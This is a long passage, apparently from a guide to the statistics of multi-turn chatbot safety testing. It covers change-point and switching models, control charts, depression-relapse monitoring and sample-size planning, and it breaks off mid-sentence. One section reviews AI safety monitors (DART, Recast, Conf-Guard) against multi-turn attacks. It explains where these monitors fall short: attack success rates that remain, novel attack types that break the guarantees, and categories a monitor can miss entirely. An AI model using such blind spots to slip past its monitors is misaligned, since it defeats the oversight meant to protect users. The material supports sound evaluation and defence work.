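A chatbot may keep to its safeguards for twelve turns and then abandon them. Once a test conversation is over, an analyst can apply change-point methods to all of it to find the turn at which that happened. A company that monitors live conversations has to decide after each reply whether to raise an alarm, without knowing what comes next. For this it can use control charts, which factories first adopted to catch faulty machines.

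### Scanning a finished conversation

Take a 20-turn conversation with failures at turns 5, 13, 14, 16, 17 and 19. If nothing changed, the best estimate of the failure rate is 6 in 20, or 30%, throughout. If the model's behaviour shifted at turn 13, the best estimates are 1 in 12 (8%) before the shift and 5 in 8 (63%) after it. To compare the two accounts, the analyst calculates how probable the observed scores are under each. The natural logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, is −12.22 with one rate and −8.73 with two. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference:

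2 × (12.22 − 8.73) ≈ 7.0

A likelihood-ratio scan repeats this calculation for each of the 19 places where the conversation could be divided and picks the one with the largest result, which here is just before turn 13.

If the six failures fell on random turns, five or more would land in the last eight only 1.8% of the time. That would be good evidence of a shift if the analyst had chosen turn 13 beforehand, but the analyst chose it because the contrast was largest there, and a search through enough turns will often find a large contrast by chance. If each of 19 independent tests had a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would give a false alarm 62% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁹). The tests in a scan aren't independent, because they use the same scores, so the true figure is lower but still several times 5%.

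A simple remedy is to shuffle the 20 scores thousands of times, run the whole scan on each shuffled version and record the largest statistic. The shift is significant at the 5% level if the real statistic is larger than 95% of these. Shuffling assumes that the order of the scores would be random without a shift, which is false when failures carry over from turn to turn. In a long series with an autoregressive effect of 0.5, even an ordinary test for a shift at one pre-chosen turn gives a false alarm about 26% of the time, rather than 5%. The analyst can instead simulate conversations that have the estimated carry-over but no shift, and scan those.

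A scan will also find a "shift" in a conversation where safety declines steadily, usually near the middle. The analyst should therefore check whether a step fits better than a straight line. Testers can also branch the conversation by sampling fresh replies from the saved histories on either side of the suspected turn, then compare the failure rates. Because those replies weren't used to choose the turn, the search doesn't bias the comparison.

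If testers use a fixed script and expect every conversation to break at the same message, they can add up each turn's statistics across conversations and then pick the largest total. This would easily find the jump at turn 19 in the late set. It would not help if each conversation breaks at a different turn.

### Several shifts and several scores

A conversation may shift more than once. A 20-turn conversation can be divided into consecutive segments in 524,288 ways (2¹⁹), and finer divisions always fit at least as well as coarser ones. Penalised segmentation therefore charges a fixed price for every extra change point and looks for the division with the lowest total:

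total = misfit within the segments + penalty × number of change points

Software can find the best division without trying every possible one, because it can build the best division of the first 15 turns from the best divisions of shorter stretches.

Whether a change point is kept depends on the penalty. In the example, dividing the conversation at turn 13 reduces the misfit by 7.0. A penalty of 2 × ln(20), or 6.0, would keep the change point, and a penalty of 3 × ln(20), or 9.0, would remove it. Analysts should report whether a change point remains across a reasonable range of penalties.

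Kernel methods don't require the analyst to specify what kind of change to look for. They begin by measuring how similar every pair of turns is. With several scores per turn, such as severity, flattery and referrals, the usual measure is:

similarity = exp(−distance² / 2h²)

The distance is between the two turns' sets of scores, and h is typically the median distance over all pairs. Turns with identical scores have a similarity of 1, and turns with very different scores have a similarity near 0. The method then divides the conversation so that turns within each segment are as similar as possible. It can detect changes in the average, the spread or the relationship between scores, but it doesn't show which of these changed.

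*Detecting long-lived autodependency changes in a multivariate system via change point detection* (Cabrieto, Adolf and colleagues, 2018) adapts the kernel method to detect changes in autocorrelation. The adapted method calculates autocorrelation in a sliding window of 25 measurements and searches these values for change points. A permutation test is used to check whether there is any change at all before the penalty determines how many change points to keep. In simulated series without a change, the false-alarm rate was about 5%, as intended. But the method rarely detected a rise of 0.2 in autocorrelation, even with 100 measurements on each side of the change, and most conversation tests are too short to fill one 25-measurement window.

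### A relapse found with hindsight

Cabrieto and colleagues applied this method to a man with a history of depression who was reducing his antidepressant dose. He agreed to report his feelings ten times a day for 239 days, and relapsed around day 127. Some theories of depression predict that moods carry over more strongly from moment to moment as a relapse approaches, because the person recovers more slowly from each upset.

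The analysis covered positive and negative emotion, worry, suspicion and mental unrest. It found one change point, at day 86, about six weeks before the relapse (p = 0.01). After that day, the autocorrelation of suspicion rose from −0.04 to 0.38 and that of negative emotion from 0.14 to 0.42. The autocorrelation of mental unrest barely changed.

This is weaker support for an early warning than it appears. The method used the entire series, so nobody running it on day 86 could have found the change point. The period after day 86 also includes 112 days after the relapse, which make up nearly three-quarters of it. The higher autocorrelations may therefore mostly reflect how the man felt once he was depressed. A fairer test would run the method on only the data up to day 100 or 120 and check whether it finds a change.

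### Models that switch between hidden states

After a change point, the series stays in its new pattern until the next change point. A switching model, also called a hidden Markov model, instead assumes that a conversation moves between a few hidden states. For example, replies might fail 2% of the time in a safe state and 30% of the time in an unsafe one. At each turn, a safe conversation might have a 2% chance of becoming unsafe, and an unsafe one a 20% chance of returning to the safe state.

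The analyst never observes the state directly but can update its probability with Bayes' rule. Suppose the chance that the conversation is in the unsafe state is 5%, and the next reply fails. The chance rises to:

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 44%

Before the next reply, the analyst allows for possible switches, which lowers the estimate to 36%. A second failure would raise it to 90%, and a safe reply would lower it to 29%. The analyst therefore treats a single failure as a possible slip, or a mistake by the judge, rather than proof that the conversation has gone wrong.

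This running estimate uses only the turns so far, so it can serve as an alarm. For a finished conversation, the analyst can also use the later turns. For example, a failure at turn 8 followed by twelve safe replies was probably a slip.

An analyst can also fit one switching model to many conversations by assuming that they all share the same failure rates and switching probabilities. Every conversation then helps to estimate those rates and probabilities. This is useful because a single 20-turn conversation may contain no switches, while 1,000 conversations may contain hundreds. The assumption is wrong when conversations carry very different risks, so the analyst may need to let switching rates differ by scenario.

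The basic model also assumes that a switch is equally likely at every turn. In the switching set, 20 of the 100 conversations became unsafe, all at turn 11. With 20 switches in 1,720 opportunities, the model would estimate a 1.2% chance of switching at every turn, so it would predict unsafe conversations from turn 2 onwards. Letting the switching probability depend on the turn number fixes this.

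Choosing the number of states is difficult for the same reason as choosing the number of classes in a growth mixture model. Cabrieto and colleagues also fitted switching models to their simulated data, using two standard measures to choose the number of states. With the more lenient measure, the false-alarm rate reached almost 15% in some settings. When the data contained one change, this measure gave three states instead of two in up to half of the simulated series. The stricter measure rarely gave false alarms but often missed real changes.

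For the man who relapsed, a two-state switching model gave a different result from the kernel method. In one state his moods hardly carried over, and in the other they carried over strongly. But he switched to the second state only briefly, and mostly after day 153, when he had already relapsed. Both methods found that carry-over increased, but only the kernel method placed the increase before the relapse. Cabrieto and colleagues acknowledge that the true pattern may be repeated short switches. Analysts of conversations should expect similar disagreements and try both kinds of model before reporting that safety broke down at a particular turn.

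### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, applies the likelihood ratio while the conversation is running. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, say 2% and 30%. Each reply then adds the logarithm of how much more probable it is at the unacceptable rate:

failure: ln(0.30 / 0.02) = +2.71
safe reply: ln(0.70 / 0.98) = −0.34

If the sum would fall below zero, it is reset to zero. Without this rule, a long run of safe replies would make the sum very negative, and the chart would need many failures to signal a change.

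Suppose the alarm goes off when the sum reaches 4, and the chatbot fails at turns 6 and 10. After turn 6 the sum is 2.71. Three safe replies reduce it to 1.70, and the failure at turn 10 raises it to 4.41, which triggers the alarm. If the sum starts at zero, two failures trigger the alarm when at most four safe turns separate them. With five safe turns between them, the sum reaches only 3.73, but a third failure soon afterwards would trigger it.

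The chart also gives a rough estimate of when the shift happened, namely just after the sum was last at zero. In this example that is turn 6.

The threshold determines both the delay and the number of false alarms. The table compares three thresholds, each with the sum starting at zero.

| Threshold | Average turns until a false alarm at 2% | False alarms in 20-turn conversations at 2% | Average delay after a rise to 30% | Alarm within ten turns of the rise |
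|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50 | 33% | 3.3 turns | 97% |
| 4 | 560 | 3% | 7.3 turns | 80% |
| 6 | 4,760 | 0.3% | 11.1 turns | 60% |

At the lowest threshold, every failure triggers the alarm. The highest threshold requires at least three failures, which is too slow for many conversations, especially when one unsafe reply can do serious harm. A CUSUM is better suited to behaviour that becomes harmful through repetition, such as repeatedly confirming a delusion.

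These figures assume a perfect judge. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, a true failure rate of 2% produces flags on 6.6% of replies. At a threshold of 4, the chart would then give a false alarm about every 65 turns instead of every 560, and about a quarter of 20-turn conversations would contain one. The designer should base the chart on the flag rates expected from the judge, here 6.6% and 29%. A flagged reply then adds only 1.48, because it is weaker evidence. Carry-over also increases false alarms, since clustered failures can trigger the alarm even if the long-run rate hasn't changed.

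### Exponentially weighted charts

For graded scores, psychologists mostly use the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. It is a running average in which older scores gradually lose weight:

new average = λ × current score + (1 − λ) × previous average

With λ at 0.1, the current score counts for 10%, the previous one for 9%, the one before that for 8.1%, and so on. The alarm goes off when this average moves too far from the person's baseline. Once the chart has run for a while, the limit is:

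limit = L × σ × √(λ / (2 − λ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores during the baseline period, and L sets how far the limit is from the baseline average. With λ at 0.1 and L at 2.4, the limit is 0.55 standard deviations from that average. If scores shifted by one standard deviation and had no random variation, the weighted average would pass the limit after eight observations. After a shift of half a standard deviation, it would pass the limit only if random variation pushed it there.

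These settings give a false alarm after about 370 observations on average. Smit and colleagues recommend choosing this number according to the cost of responding to an alarm, since a therapist's visit is more expensive than a mechanic's check of a machine. The choice often matters little for a large shift. In one of their simulated examples, a chart designed for a false alarm every 1,000 observations detected a shift only three observations later than one designed for a false alarm every 100. They prefer the EWMA to the CUSUM because the EWMA's limits have a simple formula, though the CUSUM did not consistently perform worse.

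These charts need a longer baseline than a conversation provides. The patient studies below used about a month or more of ratings from each person, whereas a 20-turn conversation might end before it provides a baseline. Testers can take the baseline from other conversations with the same model, but a conversation that is slightly worse than average from the start may then trigger the alarm even though nothing changed during it.

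What the user says also matters. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* (Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans, 2026) compared the standard EWMA chart with two versions that adjust for weekends and unpleasant events. One version subtracts the expected effect of the context from each rating. The other compares each rating with the average and spread of baseline days of the same kind, such as weekdays with an unpleasant event. In simulations, the adjusted charts detected depression up to 16 observations earlier without more false alarms. The advantage was greatest when events had a strong effect on mood and depression had a small one.

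However, false alarms came sooner when the researchers mislabelled 10–30% of events. A chart for conversations could adjust for distressed or demanding user messages in the same way, but false alarms would again come sooner if the judge mislabelled them. The adjusted chart would also miss harm the chatbot did by provoking those messages.

Schreuder and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the man who relapsed on day 127, using daily averages of 12 negative feelings. The three charts mostly gave their first warnings at about the same time. One adjusted chart flagged suspicion 25 days before the standard chart did and was the only one to flag loneliness, but both warnings were brief. Twelve charts running for the 85 or so days between the baseline and the relapse would be expected to give two or three false alarms anyway.

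### How well charts predict relapse in groups of patients

Smit and Snippe (2023) report a larger test in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*. They followed 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. The participants rated their restlessness five times a day for four months. The first 28 days served as each person's baseline, and an EWMA chart monitored the daily averages after that.

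The chart detected a rise in restlessness in 15 of the 22 people whose symptoms returned (68%) and in 5 of the 19 who stayed well (26%). In 10 of those 15, it detected the rise at least a month before symptoms returned. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Smit and Snippe had published their analysis plan in advance.

The false-alarm rate is about what would be expected from the settings. A chart that averages 318 days until a false alarm would raise one for about a quarter of healthy people within three months. Some of the 15 correct alarms were therefore probably coincidences, especially those that came long before the recurrence. Restlessness also fell significantly in 11 of the 19 people who stayed well, so many people's ratings moved away from their baseline for reasons unrelated to relapse. A monitor for conversations could have the same problem,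 since a chatbot's tone can change without its safety changing.

The results were much weaker when researchers used phone data instead of ratings. In *Digital Phenotyping of Behavioral Instability*, Salom, Leong and colleagues (2026) tracked the sleep, movement and phone use of 92 psychiatric patients. Each day, an algorithm estimated whether the patient's previous pattern of behaviour had ended. The analysis covered 40 relapses in 21 patients and counted an alarm as correct if it came in the seven days before a relapse.

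| False-positive rate | Relapses detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 61.1% |

The 5% false-positive rate applies to each day, so false alarms add up. Only about 16 of the 601 alarms (2.6%) were correct. Salom and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for clinical use. They also chose its settings using the same 40 relapses they tested it on, so it would probably do worse with new patients.

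Even the detection rates may contain little information. If a relapse counts as detected when an alarm falls on any of the seven days before it, random alarms on 5% of days would detect 30% of relapses (1 − 0.95⁷), and random alarms on 10% of days would detect 52%. Similarly, an algorithm in the same study that was given only whether each day was a weekend scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 normally means guessing, although weekends can't show whether a particular patient is getting worse. The best combination of phone data scored 0.83. Any test of a conversation alarm that accepts warnings within several turns of a failure should include random alarms for comparison.

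### AI monitors that locate a shift

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) proposes a rule for finding the meltdown onset point, the step at which an AI agent stops working coherently. The rule uses the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls, which measures how varied the calls are. Entropy is zero if the agent used the same tool five times and 2.32 bits if it used five different tools. The onset is the first step at which entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

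Khanal and colleagues applied the rule to 23,392 runs of ten open models on programming, research and document tasks. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 had a meltdown in 19% of runs, with a median onset at step 17, and MiniMax M2.5 had one in 13%, with a median onset at step 24. The other eight models had meltdowns in at most 4% of runs. Since DeepSeek and MiniMax were also among the most successful models, they conclude that capable models attempt ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control.

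A simpler explanation is that the rule detects varied tool use. In a window of five calls, entropy exceeds 1.711 bits only if the agent uses at least four different tools, which a competent agent may have good reason to do. An agent stuck in a loop with one tool has an entropy of zero, so the rule would miss it, even though looping is one of the symptoms the measure is supposed to capture. The rule identifies a step, but it isn't clear that the step marks a breakdown, and the rule doesn't measure safety.

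DART, a monitor for AI agents, locates the source of a problem more convincingly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*. It is meant to detect attacks that spread a harmful task over several steps, each of which looks acceptable alone. After each new user message or tool result, DART measures how far the model's internal activity has moved in a direction associated with harmful behaviour. It adds up these movements and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. It then identifies the message or tool result that contributed most and reminds the agent not to act on it.

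The total resembles a CUSUM but has no floor at zero, so it equals the difference between the starting position and the current one, regardless of the route in between. In an early version, harmless steps lowered one model's total by about 6 points each on average, so in all 40 harmful runs the total was highest at the first step, usually before any attack had arrived. The researchers solved this by choosing a direction in which harmless steps average about zero. A floor at zero might also have helped, since in a CUSUM it stops downward drift from accumulating.

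Wang and colleagues tested the improved version on six models. When every turn contributed to the harm, it caught all the attacks, with false alarms in an average of 12% of harmless runs (0% to 28%, depending on the model). When only about a quarter of the steps were harmful, it caught 60–85% of attacks and had no false alarms. On five of the six models, the step it identified was harmful 78–83% of the time, compared with 22–30% for a random guess. But in 13–16% of the runs it flagged, the alarm came before the first harmful step, so those detections were correct only by luck.

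DART reads the model's internal activity, so developers can use it but outside testers of closed models can't. Catching an attack also doesn't guarantee stopping it. With the reminders, attacks still succeeded in 25% of runs in the first test (down from 84%) and 52% in the second (down from 97%).

### AI monitors that classify risk

Other monitors estimate how dangerous a conversation is without looking for the turn at which it changed. Recast, described in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026), uses only the text. After each turn, it estimates the probability that the first unsafe reply will come one, two or three turns later, or not within three turns. It issues a warning when the total probability of an unsafe reply within three turns passes a threshold. These estimates are close to the hazard in survival analysis,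 and the alarm by Li and colleagues works on a similar principle.

The monitor warned of 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, and gave false alarms in 12.3% of harmless conversations. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced false alarms from 18.6% to 9.8%, but it also reduced the share of failures with a warning from 91.8% to 85.7% and the average lead from 3.32 to 2.07 turns. The 3.32-turn lead isn't entirely good, because it means that some warnings came more than three turns before the failure, although the forecast was for the next three turns.

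Longer conversations are more likely to trigger a false alarm because each turn is another chance to cross the threshold. False alarms occurred in 5.3% of harmless conversations of up to three turns and in 19.3% of those with eight or more. A threshold that suits short test conversations will therefore be too sensitive for long real ones. Half of the conversations in the data set were harmful. If only 1% were harmful in normal use, about 7% of Recast's warnings would be correct.

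Recast was also less effective against live attacks than the 88.3% suggests. Lin and colleagues measured that figure on a separate set of finished conversations. Against four automated attack methods, two of which were absent from its training data, Recast reduced the average success rate from 71.5% to 45.9%. Assuming a warning ends the conversation, it stopped only a little over a third of the attacks that would have succeeded.

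Conf-Guard offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a forecast. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *CONF-GUARD*, start with any score that falls as a conversation looks more like an attack, and end the conversation when the score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, they need a collection of past attacks with the turn of the first unsafe reply marked in each. For a guarantee of 90% with 99 past attacks, they choose the most permissive threshold that would have stopped at least 90 of them in time. The general rule for n past attacks and a guarantee of γ is:

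attacks stopped in time ≥ (n + 1) × γ

The next attack then has at least a 90% chance of ending before the user sees an unsafe reply. The proof doesn't depend on how good the score is or how it is distributed, but it requires the new attack and the past ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds if they are random draws from the same source. Turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way.

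The guarantee only covers stopping attacks early enough, so a monitor could satisfy it by refusing to start any conversation. With only 15 past attacks and a 95% guarantee, Conf-Guard would end every conversation at once, because the rule requires at least 15.2 of the 15 attacks to have been stopped, which is impossible. A useful monitor also needs a score that separates attacks from ordinary conversations.

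Zhang and colleagues allowed Conf-Guard to interrupt 5% of harmless conversations and counted the attacks that still succeeded. Between 3% and 13% of machine-generated attacks succeeded. Attacks based on prompts written by people succeeded 20% of the time against a model with its normal safeguards and 47% of the time against one instructed to comply more readily. Conf-Guard would have to interrupt far more than 5% of harmless conversations to guarantee protection against 95% of those attacks.

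Attackers can also invent methods that the past attacks don't include, which breaks the assumption behind the proof. Conf-Guard still met its target in most, but not all, tests on unfamiliar types of attack. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all attacks. A monitor could miss every attack of a type that makes up 10% of the total and still achieve 90% by stopping all the others. A developer who is worried about one type would need to collect examples of it and set a separate threshold.

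## Data needed for trends and failure rates

A test with 100 conversations of 20 turns yields 2,000 scored replies, but replies from the same conversation resemble each other, so they provide less information than 2,000 independent replies would. Ignoring this during analysis makes the error bars too narrow, and ignoring it during planning results in too few conversations.

### Why turns are not independent cases

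When an analyst averages scores over conversations of T turns, the resemblance between turns multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (T − 1) × intraclass correlation

The formula contains T − 1 because each turn shares its conversation with T − 1 others. With 20 turns and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 2,000 replies give about as much information as 300 independent ones. If 10% of them are unsafe, the standard error of that percentage is 1.7 points. Treating every reply as independent would underestimate it at 0.7 points.

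Extending the conversations to 40 turns would double the number of replies but only raise the effective sample size from 300 to 315 independent replies. Doubling the number of conversations would raise it to 600. With this correlation, the effective sample size for 100 conversations of any length can't exceed 100 / 0.3, or about 333.

The Anthropic guide *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for this problem. These add a term to the usual variance for each pair of scores from the same group. The added terms are large if scores within a group tend to be high or low together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the usual one. In a conversation test with several runs per scenario, the runs of each scenario should form a group.

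Resampling is an alternative. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on AI agents that operate computers, recommends repeatedly drawing scenarios at random with replacement, then drawing runs within each scenario, and recalculating the result each time.

### How many conversations a trend requires

A growth curve's mean slope is uncertain for two reasons. The scores are noisy, which blurs each conversation's slope, and the true slopes differ between conversations. The noise adds the squared standard error of a single conversation's slope, given earlier, in which T(T² − 1) / 12 is the sum of the turns' squared distances from the middle of the conversation. For N conversations, therefore:

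variance of the mean slope = (τ₁² + σ² / [T(T² − 1) / 12]) / N

To detect a mean slope β₁ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, β₁ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. This gives:

N = 2.80² × (τ₁² + σ² / [T(T² − 1) / 12]) / β₁²

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the mean slope is 0.02 per turn. If the noise's standard deviation were 10 points on a 100-point scale, the score would change by an average of 0.2 points per turn, or 3.8 points from turn 1 to turn 20.

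| Turns per conversation | Conversations needed | Replies to score | Turns of text to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 517 | 4,136 | 18,612 |
| 20 | 79 | 1,580 | 16,590 |
| 50 | 51 | 2,550 | 65,025 |

The last column assumes that the judge rereads the whole conversation for every reply. Lengthening each conversation from 8 to 20 turns greatly reduces the number of conversations needed, because the noise in a slope shrinks with roughly the cube of the conversation's length. Going from 20 to 50 turns reduces that number by only 28 and quadruples the amount the judge has to read.

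Even if conversations were infinitely long, about 49 would still be needed (2.80² × 0.05² / 0.02²), because measuring the slopes of some conversations perfectly does not determine the slopes of others. A planner who ignored this variation in slopes would conclude that two conversations of 50 turns are enough. *Sample size calculations for n-of-1 trials* (2021), on medical trials that analyse each patient separately, similarly reports that the total number of measurements needed rises linearly with the variance of the slopes, and more steeply when each patient supplies more measurements.

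Comparing two models takes more conversations because both slopes are uncertain. To detect a difference of 0.02 between their slopes, testers need 158 conversations of 20 turns from each model, or 316 in total, which is four times as many as for one trend. A formula for two equal groups in *The Design of Observational Longitudinal Studies* (2022) implies the same fourfold increase, though it leaves out differences between individual slopes and so sets no minimum number of conversations that applies however long they are. Running both models on the same scenarios reduces the number needed if their slopes tend to be steep in the same scenarios. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' slopes, 109 scenarios would be enough.

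These figures are based on a straight-line trend. If scores changed by 0.02 per turn until turn 10 and then levelled off, a line fitted to 20 turns would have a slope of 0.009 and a line fitted to 50 turns only 0.002, so the early change would be harder to find in longer conversations. *How important is the linearity assumption in a sample size calculation*, which simulated clinical trials, found that curved trends moved statistical power away from its planned level in some settings but left it near 80% in others. As a very rough guide, Newsom suggests planning for perhaps twice as many groups and time points when trends are curved.

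Two designs can have the same power to detect the mean slope but different power to detect that slopes vary. In the 8-turn design above, about 10% of the variation in the fitted slopes is real, compared with 62% in the 20-turn design. A simple test of whether the fitted slopes vary more than noise alone would explain detects the real variation about half of the time with the 517 short conversations, and almost always with the 79 longer ones. *LIFESPAN*, a planning tool for long-term studies, is designed to help with such trade-offs between participants, measurements, duration and precision. Newsom's rule of thumb for detecting varying slopes is 100 to 200 groups with about ten cases each, but the example shows that the sample needed depends heavily on how much the slopes differ.

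Sample size is easy to plan when the predictor is turn number, because the model's replies can't change it. Planning is harder when the predictor is a simulated user's distress, which may depend on earlier replies. *Power Estimation for Longitudinal Studies with Time-Dependent Covariates* (Ramezani and Hurst, 2026) warns that standard power tools can mislead in such cases. In its simulations, studies with a predictor that responded to earlier outcomes needed larger samples before their actual power approached the calculated power.

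### New scenarios or repeated runs

Testers who can afford 200 conversations could write 20 scenarios and run each ten times, or write 200 and run each once. If they give each conversation one score, the variance of the average is:

error variance = scenario variance / S + run variance / (S × R)

S is the number of scenarios and R is the number of runs of each. Suppose the scenario variance is 0.04 and the run variance is 0.16, which would fit a pass/fail score with a failure rate of about 28%.

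20 scenarios, ten runs: 0.04 / 20 + 0.16 / 200 = 0.0028
200 scenarios, one run: 0.04 / 200 + 0.16 / 200 = 0.0010

The standard error is 5.3 percentage points for the 20 scenarios and 3.2 for the 200 single runs. Even with unlimited runs per scenario, the 20 scenarios would have an error variance of 0.002, twice that of the 200 single runs.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this trade-off by testing 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so the repeats added little. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Luettgau and colleagues (discussed below) saw the same pattern in ten runs of tasks for AI agents.

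The limit may be less strict for conversations, which can diverge after a small early difference. Zhou and colleagues tested single answers at a low randomness setting and caution against applying their figures to multi-turn tests. With the invented variances above, repeating the same scenarios would narrow the interval by at most 55%, however many repeats were run.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of using a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added new questions first and then new prompt wordings. For safety replies, the choice of judge was the largest source of error, and adding scenarios or repeats would not reduce it.

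A new scenario can cost much more than another run, however, especially if a clinician has to write and check it. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per scenario as:

R = √(run variance / scenario variance × cost of a scenario / cost of a run)

With the variances above, R is 2 if a scenario costs as much as a run and 10 if it costs 25 times as much. In the second case, twenty scenarios with ten runs each would be a sensible use of the money.

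Generating variations automatically takes less work than writing new scenarios, but a variation isn't a fully new scenario. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) expanded 18 real cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios, 120 per case, by changing details such as the user's age, gender and income. If scores from the same case had an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the 2,160 scenarios would estimate the average score about as precisely as 59 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) correctly handles paraphrases of the same question by resampling whole questions. An analyst of the 2,160 scenarios could likewise resample the 18 cases.

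*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* collected 449 daily replies from 15 models, all to one script about one user. More replies to that script could show these models' behaviour in greater detail, but not whether the models would rank in the same order with a different user.

Testers still need to repeat some runs, because they can't estimate the noise if they run everything only once (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026). Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between repeated runs to set the width of the confidence interval, which can be narrower when the runs agree.

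Repeats are also the right choice if testers care only about a fixed set of scenarios, such as 20 situations that a regulator has specified. Scenario variance then no longer adds to the error, and ten runs of each scenario leave an error variance of 0.0008. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on a fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which employs them, notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

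### Testing models on the same scenarios

Comparing two models scenario by scenario cancels out much of each scenario's difficulty. Miller's sample-size formula for this paired comparison is:

n = 2.80² × (ω² + σ_A² / K_A + σ_B² / K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance across scenarios in the true difference between the models, σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' run variances, and K_A and K_B are their numbers of runs per scenario.

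In Miller's example, two models' true scores are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, with a correlation of 0.5 and no run variance. Miller gives the variance of the difference between the true scores, ω², as 1/9 and concludes that detecting a difference of three percentage points requires 969 questions. But an even spread between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, and 727 questions are enough.

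Run variance affects the number of questions needed much more than this error does. If each true score is instead the chance of passing, and testers observe only passes and failures, each model has a run variance of 1/6. The test then needs 3,634 questions with one run each, or 1,018 with ten runs each. One run per question is still more efficient if adding questions takes no effort, because it needs fewer runs in total, but ten runs are attractive when good scenarios are scarce.

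Pairing may help little until testers average over several runs, because chance differences between runs don't cancel. With 200 scenarios, a correlation of 0.5 between the models and the earlier variances of 0.04 and 0.16, pairing lowers the error variance of the difference from 0.0020 to 0.0018 with one run per scenario, and from 0.00056 to 0.00036 with ten. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparisons can reveal differences several times smaller, especially when most of the noise comes from repeated runs.

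### Hierarchical models for small tests

Miller's error bars rely on approximations that work well with hundreds of scenarios but can fail with a few dozen. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) offer an alternative in *HiBayES*, a software package from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. The package fits multilevel Bayesian models, which, like growth curve models, pull uncertain estimates for small groups towards the overall average.

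An example from Luettgau and colleagues combines 1,257 coding questions, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47%, with 6,768 reasoning questions, on which it scored about 84%. The plain average is 78% because most of the questions test reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall score halfway between the two domains, at roughly 66%, and Luettgau and colleagues consider the plain average an overestimate. But the right weights depend on what the score is for, so neither number is correct in general. In a safety test, testers could weight self-harm and violence by how often each occurs in real use, or report a separate score for each.

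Luettgau and colleagues also propose that two models perform equivalently if one's credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is risky in small safety tests. Suppose one model fails in 5 of 100 conversations and another in 0 of 10. With a flat prior, the intervals run from about 2% to 11% and from 0% to 24%. The models would count as equivalent under this rule, even though ten conversations are too few to tell. It is better to estimate the difference between the models and check whether its credible interval contains only differences small enough to ignore.

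*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared the package's models with simpler methods. On a test of AI agents, the models' estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. This stability helps with small tests, but a strong prior makes estimates stable even when they are inaccurate, so analysts should check how much their results change with a weaker prior.

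### Rare failures

If a model fails in none of 100 conversations, the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p) / n), is zero. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If a fraction p of conversations contain a failure, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. After 100 conversations without a failure, the limit is about 3%. Getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations, and a service with a million similar conversations a day could still have up to 1,000 failures a day. (All of this assumes that the judge misses no failures.)

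The sample size n must be the number of independent cases. If 20 scenarios are run ten times each with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1.5% if all 200 runs are independent. It is 14% if each scenario either always fails or never does, because repeat runs then add no information. If 5% of all scenarios always caused a failure, a random set of 20 would include none of them 36% of the time, while a random set of 200 would almost always include at least one.

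When failures do occur, the precision of an estimated hazard depends on how many there are. If failures are rare and independent, the standard error of the log hazard is about 1 / √d, where d is the number of failures. With ten failures, the 95% interval runs from about half to about twice the estimate, whether the failures came from 500 turns or 50,000.

To compare two models, the analyst combines their errors:

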